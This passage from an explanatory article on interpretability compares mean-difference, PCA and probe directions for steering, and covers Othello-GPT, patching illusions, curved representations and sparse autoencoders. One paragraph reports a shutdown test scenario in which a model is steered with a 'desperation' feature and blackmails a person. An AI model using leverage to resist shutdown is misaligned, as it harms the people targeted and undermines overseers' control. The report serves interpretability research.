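The second number can't be used by itself to identify the language, but it helps to correct the first. If both numbers are high, the text is probably just long. The probe therefore subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. The averages for French and English are still 1 apart, but the variance falls from 1 to $1 + 0.64 - 1.28 = 0.36$ and the standard deviation to 0.6, so the separation rises from 1.0 to 1.67 standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, the best threshold classifies 80% of texts correctly, compared with 69% along the mean difference. The probe's direction is about 39° away from $\mu$.

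The averages of the two classes are farthest apart along the mean difference, but another direction can separate the classes better relative to their spread, as in this example. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the mean difference as the direction that "maximally separates the two classes", which is true only of the distance between the averages.

PCA turns towards directions with a lot of variation, and a probe turns away from them. The table shows how far each result lies from $\mu$, assuming for simplicity that the paired differences have the same covariance matrix as the activations within each group. A minus sign means that the direction is on the other side of $\mu$.

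| Covariance matrix | $\mu$ | Centred PCA | PCA with random signs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$ | (2, 0) | Arbitrary | 0° | 0° |
| $\mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$ | (4, 0) | 90° | 0° | 0° |
| $\mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$ | (2, 0) | 90° | 90° | 0° |
| 1 on the diagonal, 0.8 elsewhere | (1, 0) | 45° | 29° | −39° |

The probe gives the same direction as the mean difference whenever $\mu$ is an eigenvector of $W$, however short $\mu$ is. PCA with random signs does so only if $\mu$ is also long enough. In the last row, the PCA and probe directions are 68° apart, with the mean difference between them, even though both come from the same data.

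Most probes use logistic regression and not linear discriminant analysis. The two give the same direction if both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance and there is plenty of data. In practice a model's activations often have more dimensions than the researcher has examples, and then the direction depends on how she trains the probe. Im and Li show that if the weights start at zero, the first step of training moves them along the mean difference. Later steps turn them away from it. Penalising large weights has a similar effect to stopping early. In linear discriminant analysis, one can imitate such a penalty by adding a number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $W$:

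$$w = (W + \lambda I)^{-1}\mu .$$

In the French example, the angle between the probe and $\mu$ is 39° for $\lambda = 0$, 22° for $\lambda = 1$ and 5° for $\lambda = 9$. Two researchers who both report "the probe direction" may therefore have vectors that differ mainly because they chose different values of $\lambda$.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brain recordings. Each electrode on a person's scalp picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain. Researchers train linear classifiers on these mixed signals to work out what the person is seeing or doing. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) explains why the electrodes with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that record the relevant activity.

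Suppose one electrode records a signal plus some noise, and another records only the same noise. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The second electrode's weight is as large as the first's, even though it records none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call weights that extract a signal from data a filter. A pattern instead describes how the recordings change when the signal changes, and here it is $(1, 0)$ because only the first recording changes.

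One can turn a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix $C$ of the data. For a probe from linear discriminant analysis with equally large groups, this gives

$$C\,W^{-1}\mu = \left(W + \tfrac14\mu\mu^\top\right)W^{-1}\mu = \left(1 + \tfrac14\,\mu^\top W^{-1}\mu\right)\mu .$$

The term in brackets on the right is a number, so the probe's pattern is a multiple of the mean difference. In the French example, $C$ has 1.25 and 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the filter $(1, -0.8)$ gives $(0.61, 0)$, which points along $\mu$.

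Steering by adding the mean difference changes an activation in the way that activations differ on average between English and French texts. Adding the probe's weights instead raises the first number and lowers the second, although the two normally rise and fall together and the second is not lower for French texts. The resulting activation may be unlike any that the model produces when it reads real text.

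How much the output changes also depends on the later layers. Suppose they respond to the sum of the two numbers. Adding one unit along the mean difference raises the sum by 1, but adding one unit along the probe's direction, $(0.78, -0.62)$, raises it by only 0.16. If the later layers instead subtract 0.8 times the second number from the first, as the probe does, the mean difference still raises the result by 1, but the probe's direction raises it by 1.28. So we can't tell which vector steers better from the statistics of the activations alone.

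### An experiment on happier scenarios

Zou and colleagues compared these constructions in one of the earliest experiments to use the same directions for both detection and control. They used Llama 2 13B and pairs of short scenarios in which one is more pleasant for the person involved, a property they call utility. They made five directions:

- the difference between the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate"
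- the first principal component of unlabelled activations
- the difference between the centres of two clusters that an algorithm called K-means found without labels
- the mean difference between pleasant and unpleasant scenarios
- the weights of a logistic regression

They tested each direction in three ways. First, they used it to classify new scenarios. Second, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model write 40 more tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate model then judged whether the continuation with the direction added had the more positive sentiment. Third, they removed the direction from the activations and measured how much accuracy fell.

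Logistic regression classified the scenarios best, but adding or removing its direction changed little or nothing. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" classified and steered well, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. PCA and K-means had strong effects in all three tests, and the mean difference did best overall.

PCA could easily have failed here, because Zou and colleagues applied it to the activations rather than to matched differences. It succeeded because the activations varied mainly in pleasantness. In their plot of the first ten components, the first had far more variance than the others. In the terms used above, $\mu$ was long enough to dominate $C$ even with a weight of only a quarter.

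Zou and colleagues conclude that the logistic regression had identified only a correlate of utility. Given the difference between filters and patterns, the probe may instead have found the information that the model uses, but with a direction suited to reading that information and not to changing it. This would also explain the removal test. In the French example, removing the mean difference leaves French and English with the same average, whereas removing the probe's direction leaves 62% of the original distance between them. One could test this explanation by multiplying the logistic regression's weights by the covariance matrix and steering with the result. If the new direction worked, the original probe would have identified the right information, and only its direction would have been unsuitable for steering.

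### Comparisons from 2026

More recently, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression probes with mean differences layer by layer. For compassion, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, so the choice of method hardly mattered. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37°, which is nearly as large as in the French example.

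The Qwen model was also the one in which honest and dishonest examples overlapped most. According to the paper, the probe's direction differs from the mean difference when the groups overlap because this lets it classify more examples correctly, and the paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. That is reasonable for detection, but it doesn't follow for steering, since the extra accuracy can come from cancelling noise. The paper also uses the probe's threshold to determine which tokens need steering, which avoids this problem and could leave activations that are already positive unchanged.

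Researchers also choose between the methods for reasons that have little to do with steering performance. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) makes vectors for an empathetic and a formal style by applying PCA to the differences and their negatives. The vectors for the two styles had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 with PCA, 0.49 with logistic regression and 0.53 with the mean difference, and the paper adopts PCA because it made the styles most distinct. But distinctness alone doesn't show that a method is better, since two random directions would be even more distinct. Empathetic and formal writing may share features, such as complete sentences, so a higher similarity could be more accurate.

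No single method does best in every test of behaviour. Xu and colleagues steered two models with vectors made from truthful and false answers, then tested the steered models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and type of question | Unsteered | Mean difference | PCA | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, multiple choice | 55.1 | 60.1 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
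| Qwen2.5 1.5B, free answers | 27.2 | 30.1 | 28.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 50.6 | 56.8 | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | 43.5 | 45.9 | 45.3 | 44.3 |

The mean difference scored highest of the three in every row except one, where PCA scored almost six points higher. The probe scored lowest each time, though in Llama's multiple-choice test it was nearly level with the mean difference. These results fit Im and Li's claim that the mean difference is generally strong, but not their claim that PCA is weak.

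Steering vectors are hard to compare in language models, because researchers have to rely on another model's ratings of how honest or happy a text is. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, avoided this problem by steering a network that generates particle collisions and was trained on data recorded at the Large Hadron Collider. This let them measure the result in physical units. Among the muon pairs the network generates, those that come from a Z boson form a peak at a particular mass. The researchers tried to move that peak without changing the rest of the mass spectrum.

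They first computed a mean difference and trained a probe on the activations, but these changed the spectrum in ways that had no clear physical meaning. They then turned to gradients, which measure how much a small change to each activation would alter the mass of a muon pair. From these they computed a mean difference, a direction from Fisher's discriminant, and a direction that makes the average squared response large for Z bosons and small for everything else. The last method, the Fukunaga–Koontz transform, resembles uncentred PCA but compares two groups.

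All three directions moved the peak. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues chose strengths that moved it about equally far, then measured how much the number of muon pairs changed in the lower part of the spectrum, where it should have stayed the same. At the strongest negative setting, the number changed by an average of 36% with the mean difference, 72% with Fisher's discriminant and 11% with the Fukunaga–Koontz direction. The mean difference considers only average responses. If half of the other muon pairs would move by $+5$ and half by $-5$, their average response is zero and the method treats them as unaffected. Fisher's discriminant penalises that spread, but not a shift shared by all the other pairs. The Fukunaga–Koontz method penalises both the spread and the shared shift because it squares the responses before averaging them.

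The choice of examples can affect the direction more than the choice among these formulas. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. Two of its methods use mean differences but build the contrasting examples differently. At the same layer, their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in Gemma 3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and $-0.01$ in Qwen 3.5 9B.

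The paper also trains vectors directly, adjusting them until the model's behaviour changes as intended. In all three models, these vectors were almost perpendicular to both mean differences. Their cosine similarities were within 0.04 of zero, about what you would expect from unrelated directions in a space of that size. They still changed behaviour by a comparable amount. This is possible because later layers can respond to more than one direction. If the output depends on the sum of two numbers in the activation, adding 1 to either number has the same effect, although the two changes are perpendicular.

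## Does a direction that detects or steers a behaviour reveal its mechanism?

If two perpendicular vectors can change a behaviour by about the same amount, the success of either one doesn't show that the model relies on its direction without steering. A researcher can make three separate claims about a direction: that it carries information about a property, that changing the activation along it changes the model's behaviour, and that the model normally uses it, meaning that later layers respond to the differences ordinary texts produce along it.

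The French example in the first section showed that the first claim doesn't imply the second. Changing the example slightly shows that the second doesn't imply the third. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 5 for French text and 0 for English, and the second is 0 for every text. The later layers write French whenever the sum is above 3. If a researcher adds 5 to the second number on an English text, the model writes French. But without that intervention the second number is always 0, so it plays no part in how the model normally chooses a language.

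A probe would reveal the problem here, because the second number carries no information. Activation patching would reveal it too, since copying that number from a French text into an English one replaces 0 with 0. But a direction can pass both tests even if the model doesn't use it, although inferring use from these tests worked well in a network that plays Othello.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, the small model from the first section, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, with no board, colours or rules. After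 training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues left every game that opened at C5 out of the training data, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time on the trained network, compared with at least 25% on the random one. The trained network therefore contained information about the board, but apparently did not represent it along directions.

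To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output showed one disc with its colour flipped. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that directions were enough to identify the discs after all. When the probes were trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of its colour, the error fell to 0.4%.

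A little algebra shows why linear probes for colour had failed. Let $o$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black when $o$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe given both numbers computes the score $\alpha o + \beta t + \gamma$. The scores for the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, add up to $2\gamma$, and so do the scores for the two white cases, so no threshold can have both black cases above it and both white cases below. A small neural network can compute the colour from $o$ and $t$, so the non-linear probe had itself been converting ownership into colour.

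In what Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, researchers propose a concept and search the network for something that matches it. A weakness of this approach is that the network may not use the concept they proposed. For example, a person looking at an Othello board would naturally think in terms of black and white, but Othello-GPT used different concepts. Reverse engineering works in the opposite order, starting with the network's parts and then working out their roles.

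The linear directions also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer instead of using gradient descent. They scored each edit by taking the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counting the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

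| Change to the board | Errors without an edit | Errors after gradient descent | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| A disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Probe weights worked almost perfectly for steering here, although they had steered poorly in the experiment on happier scenarios. Later layers respond to these directions, but none of these results shows how the network computes who owns a disc.

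### How Othello-GPT computes the board

A direction helps with that question because the residual stream is a sum. The projection onto a direction $d$ is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component that has written to the stream:

$$r \cdot d = r^{(0)}\cdot d + \sum_i \left(a^{(i)}\cdot d + m^{(i)}\cdot d\right)$$

If the projection onto the "empty" direction for square A4 falls by 6 when someone plays there, and one attention head contributes 5 of that drop, the researcher knows to examine that head.

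Nanda and colleagues used this to explain how the network tracks empty squares. Each token represents the square where a player has just moved, and an occupied square never becomes empty again. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to the current token position. The vector they add for a move points almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of $-0.86$. A probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before these heads acted and 98.9% accurate immediately afterwards.

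Ownership is harder, because a disc can be flipped many times. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it made the network predict moves as if the disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. A program could track the board by applying these flips one move at a time, but an eight-layer transformer has too few layers to do this for up to 60 moves.

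*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced part of the ownership calculation in one game. At move 8, one attention head collected information from earlier positions. The same player was about to move at moves 6 and 8, so a disc that was "mine" at move 6 was still "mine" at move 8, and the head could copy that information directly. Three discs that were "mine" at move 7 had become "yours" at move 8, and the network represented them as "yours".

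*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found in earlier work by Lin and others, that follows a rule about one row of the board: if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

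Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules described what the neurons do. A move at a given square can be legal because of a diagonal or a row, for example. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one such pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only a different one did. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in about two thirds of the first group, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

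The network may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover all 64 squares. When few empty squares are left, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so a successful edit does not rule out a second way of finding legal moves that nobody has described.

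Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and, without labelled examples, recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy. This result makes it much more likely that such networks generally learn to represent the board. Two years after learning to read and edit that representation with simple directions, researchers still have only a partial account of how even one small network computes it, although the game's rules are known.

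### A successful patch through an unused pathway

In Othello-GPT, the directions that carried the information were also the ones the network responded to. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass both tests even if the model's normal computation takes a different path. They patched activations along a single direction $v$. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two inputs, the patch gives the second activation the first one's projection and leaves the rest alone:

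$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A\cdot v - h_B\cdot v)\,v$$

The smallest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It first computes three hidden numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and then the output $0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$, so only the third number carries the input to the output. They call the first number disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant because it would affect the output but is always 0.

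The direction $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$ combines the disconnected and dormant numbers. Inputs of 5 and 1 produce the hidden numbers $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, whose projections onto $v$ are 3.54 and 0.71. To patch from the first input into the second, we add the difference along $v$, which turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. A probe would succeed too, because the projection onto $v$ varies with the input. But the third number, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The output changed because the patch carried the difference in the disconnected number over to the dormant one.

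MLP blocks have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each block turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the task described earlier, in which the model reads a sentence that mentions Mary once and John twice and should finish it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task.

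To find a direction in this block, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output in the intended way. For each patch, they measured the percentage it removed of Mary's lead over John in the model's scores. If a patch removes more than 100%, John scores higher than Mary on average.

| What they patched | Lead removed | Predictions changed to John |
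|---|---|---|
| All neuron values in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block removed nearly half of the lead, but patching the entire block removed none of it. The same happens in the toy network, where replacing the first two numbers together turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1. The direction in the residual stream passed the further checks. Patching it still removed 127.5% of the lead after a similar correction, and the direction lies where the earlier work had located the signal.

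The same effect may explain why researchers can change a fact that a model recalls, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by editing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it too could work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard the cases as discoveries about how a network spreads information over many neurons, and argue that an activation will naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers.

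They also apply the test to the toy network's third number, which plainly carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. In their calculation, patching with this shorter vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test rejects the right answer. But the result depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction requires a unit vector, here $(0, 0.89, 0.45)$, which gives an output of 5. The suspect direction also gives 5, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same unit vector. The toy network has only one output, so it is too simple for this test to tell the good direction from the bad one.

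Makelov and colleagues call the labels in the toy network artificial, because rotating the three hidden numbers can make the suspect direction the axis that carries the signal. But they argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with numbers in the residual stream, which is a separate part of the model.

The criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of predictions, in a model that completes over 90% of these sentences correctly. They would call that a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach around 85%. The share of the lead removed can also be large when the probabilities barely change. If "Mary" and "John" are the only options and the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues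 had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the prediction by itself.

Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual recall, which trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction that only has to produce one known answer can easily succeed without representing anything general. They want researchers to train directions on many examples and test them on new ones.

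Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 and also found the signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching changed about 70% of predictions, and hardly any of it in the MLP block. The two groups agree about where the model carries the information. Insisting on a high success rate would have kept a researcher from being misled in this case, but the toy network's patch succeeds every time, so a high success rate can't rule out a dormant pathway. Patching the whole component, as well as the direction inside it, is a useful extra check.

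### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Makelov and colleagues were concerned with directions that researchers find by intervening. In the 2025 essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, researchers at Apollo Research raised a broader objection to methods that analyse only activations. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which its computations use. PCA and sparse autoencoders are methods for finding features of the activations, and the researchers give several reasons why they may miss features of the model.

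One reason a direction may not reveal a mechanism is that activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers $(x, y)$ that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes $x$ and $y$ separately. The curve will show up in its activations even though no step of the computation depends on it.

The same activations can also have more than one sensible description. A network might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. If later layers use colour and shape separately, the natural features are "blue", "red", "square" and "circle". A method designed to keep as few features active as possible will instead use the four combinations as its features, because each object then needs only one feature instead of two. We can't tell from the activations alone which description matches the later layers.

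The last reason is that computing something useful produces by-products. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of $x$ by setting one neuron to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the other to $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and adding them:

| Input | Neuron values | Sum (the output) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

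The first principal component of the neuron values is $(0.71, -0.71)$, which measures the difference and accounts for 91% of the variance. The output uses only the sum, which accounts for the other 9%. With two neurons, PCA at least returns the sum as its second component. The essay's example uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$, and probably none of their components would match the one direction the output uses. In a large model, thousands of such calculations may overlap in the same layer.

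In the long discussion included with *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one commenter argued that researchers can already tell the two kinds of feature apart by changing the feature and watching the output. The reply in defence of the essay was that this gives some evidence, but that changing a direction close to the right one would also change the output. Another commenter argued that it is useful to know that a model represents red squares, even if it combines "red" with "square" internally, because one can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red". The reply was that the raw neuron values are useful in the same way, since they contain everything in the layer, and that the difficulty is finding the combinations the model uses.

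The essay's defenders agreed that this argument is not conclusive and said that is why the title has "may be". Its examples show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Lampinen and colleagues found a related bias in a trained network, where an easy feature dominated the variance although a hard one mattered just as much. The argument seems decisive against treating a principal component as part of a mechanism merely because it has a large variance or a recognisable meaning. It is weaker against using PCA to suggest directions and then testing them.

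The proposed remedies all use more information about the computation, such as activations from several layers, gradients, or the weights. In the absolute-value network, the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron values is always $(1, 1)$, which is the direction of the sum. Using several layers isn't enough on its own. If an MLP block only rotates a curve that came from the data, the curve will be in the activations before and after the block, and a method trained on both will still find it.

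### What a vector does downstream

To understand how a steering vector works, we need to know which later components it affects. If we ignore the layers in between and the rescaling of activations, adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream changes the input to a later neuron with input weights $w$ by $\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$. With the restaurant vector $v = (4, 0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the input to a neuron with weights $(0.5, 1, 0)$ rises by 2, while the input to one with weights $(1, 3, -4)$ doesn't change. Even a large effect on a neuron may make no difference if that neuron is seldom active in such texts.

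Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) uses this idea to explain why features that look alike can steer differently. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which replace MLP blocks in attribution graphs. For each feature, the researchers listed the later features it connected to most strongly, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together.

Two of the features responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green. Both were active on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The first was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second was connected to features for the hexadecimal codes that specify colours in software. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer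 from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then put together ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that steered the model. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
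|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions of whether a feature would steer, based on what activates it, were hardly better than chance. Using the feature's downstream connections improved the predictions, but they were still poor. On the measure used, ranking the right feature second out of four would give 0.33. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as early, informal findings, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

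In one test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 is given information that someone plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model usually identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to use the information. Of several features related to desperation, only one was connected to features for acting on desperation rather than just describing it. Adding that feature made the model blackmail the person, while adding the others had no effect.

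The researchers expect the method to work for any vector in the residual stream, which would include mean differences and probe directions, but they tested it only on transcoder features. Downstream connections are also only half of a mechanism, the half that can show how a "desperation" vector leads to blackmail. Learning why the model would become desperate in an ordinary conversation requires tracing the computation backwards from the feature, as Nanda and colleagues did for empty squares.

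### Counting characters along a curve

Some properties have no single direction to trace. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42, so "tin" would have fitted but "aluminum" and its full stop did not.

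Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components were needed to capture 95% of its variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, because a suitable weighting of those dimensions gives a nearly straight scale. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model counts along a single direction.

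The model uses this six-dimensional space. Removing it made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activation in this space with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads compare vectors by dot products, so if count and width were positions along one direction, a head would simply multiply them. For a width of 50, a count of 45 would give 2,250 and a count of 60 would give 3,000, with no peak near the end of the line. Now put each number on a circle, at an angle of two degrees per character. The dot product of count $i$ and width $k$ is then

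$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(k-i)\big),$$

which is largest when they match. Rotating one of the circles by 10 degrees moves the peak to five characters before the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the model's more complicated curve. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and the matching width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by the head's weights, the similarity was close to 1 between a count and a slightly larger width. One head can't distinguish all the distances, because its response rises to a peak and then falls. The first head they describe, for example, gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Other heads peak at different distances, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the distances. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular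 directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain the behaviour with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They used an attribution graph to find better quantities to probe for. As with colour in Othello, the probes depended on the researchers' guess about what to look for.

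### Steering in a straight line

Curved representations also cause trouble for steering vectors, which move activations in a straight line. If a model represents the values 300, 500 and 700 by the points $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ on a half circle, the mean difference between 700 and 300 is $(-2, 0)$. Adding half of it to the point for 300 should give the point for 500, $(0, 1)$, but gives $(0, 0)$, which is not on the curve.

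Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, observed something like this in the small model Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one had nearly the same average and spread as the list. When they varied the distribution's average from 300 to 700 and kept its standard deviation at 100, the activations lay along a curve.

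They then tried to move the model's prediction from an average of 300 to 500. Adding a multiple of the mean difference raised the average but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving the activation along the curve raised the average and kept the spread close to 100. A researcher who measured only the average would have judged both methods successful. Steering with the difference between two probes' weights also spread the predictions out. Following a series of probes along the curve avoided this only between about 300 and 500.

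A working model can also make widely spread predictions. When the average of the numbers in the list suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predictions widened even without steering, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. But the steered model had received no new evidence that could make it uncertain.

Probes had a similar limit. Sarfati and colleagues could identify each average with 87–99% accuracy, depending on the layer, using a separate set of weights for each value. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate as they applied it further along the curve. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so a single direction works well for small changes or for a property with only two values, such as who owns a disc in Othello.

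Both studies involve quantities that can be measured exactly, so researchers could plot the activations in order and see the curve. Texts are much harder to order by how honest or sycophantic they are. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to ordinary language, so researchers who steer such behaviours usually don't know whether a straight line is the right path.

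## Do sparse autoencoders find what simpler linear methods miss?

PCA works without labels, unlike probes and mean differences, but it can't separate features that a network stores in superposition. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such features, also without labels. They rely on the assumption that a model has very many features but uses only a few on any one token.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

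A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation $h$ into one coefficient for each feature in a large set:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h + b_i)$$

The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The vectors $e_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ and the numbers $b_i$ start at random or simple values. Training adjusts them on a large collection of activations to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

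$$\mathcal{L} = |h-\hat h|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,|d_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $|d_i|$, training could reduce the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The three features at 120 degrees from the first section show why the penalty helps. Suppose only feature 2 is present, so the activation is $(-0.5, 0.87)$. An autoencoder whose directions match the three features can rebuild it with a single coefficient of 1, at a penalty of $\lambda$. An autoencoder whose directions point left, right, up and down needs coefficients of 0.5 for left and 0.87 for up, at a penalty of $1.37\lambda$. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty favours the directions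 that match the features, whereas PCA has no criterion for choosing between the two sets.

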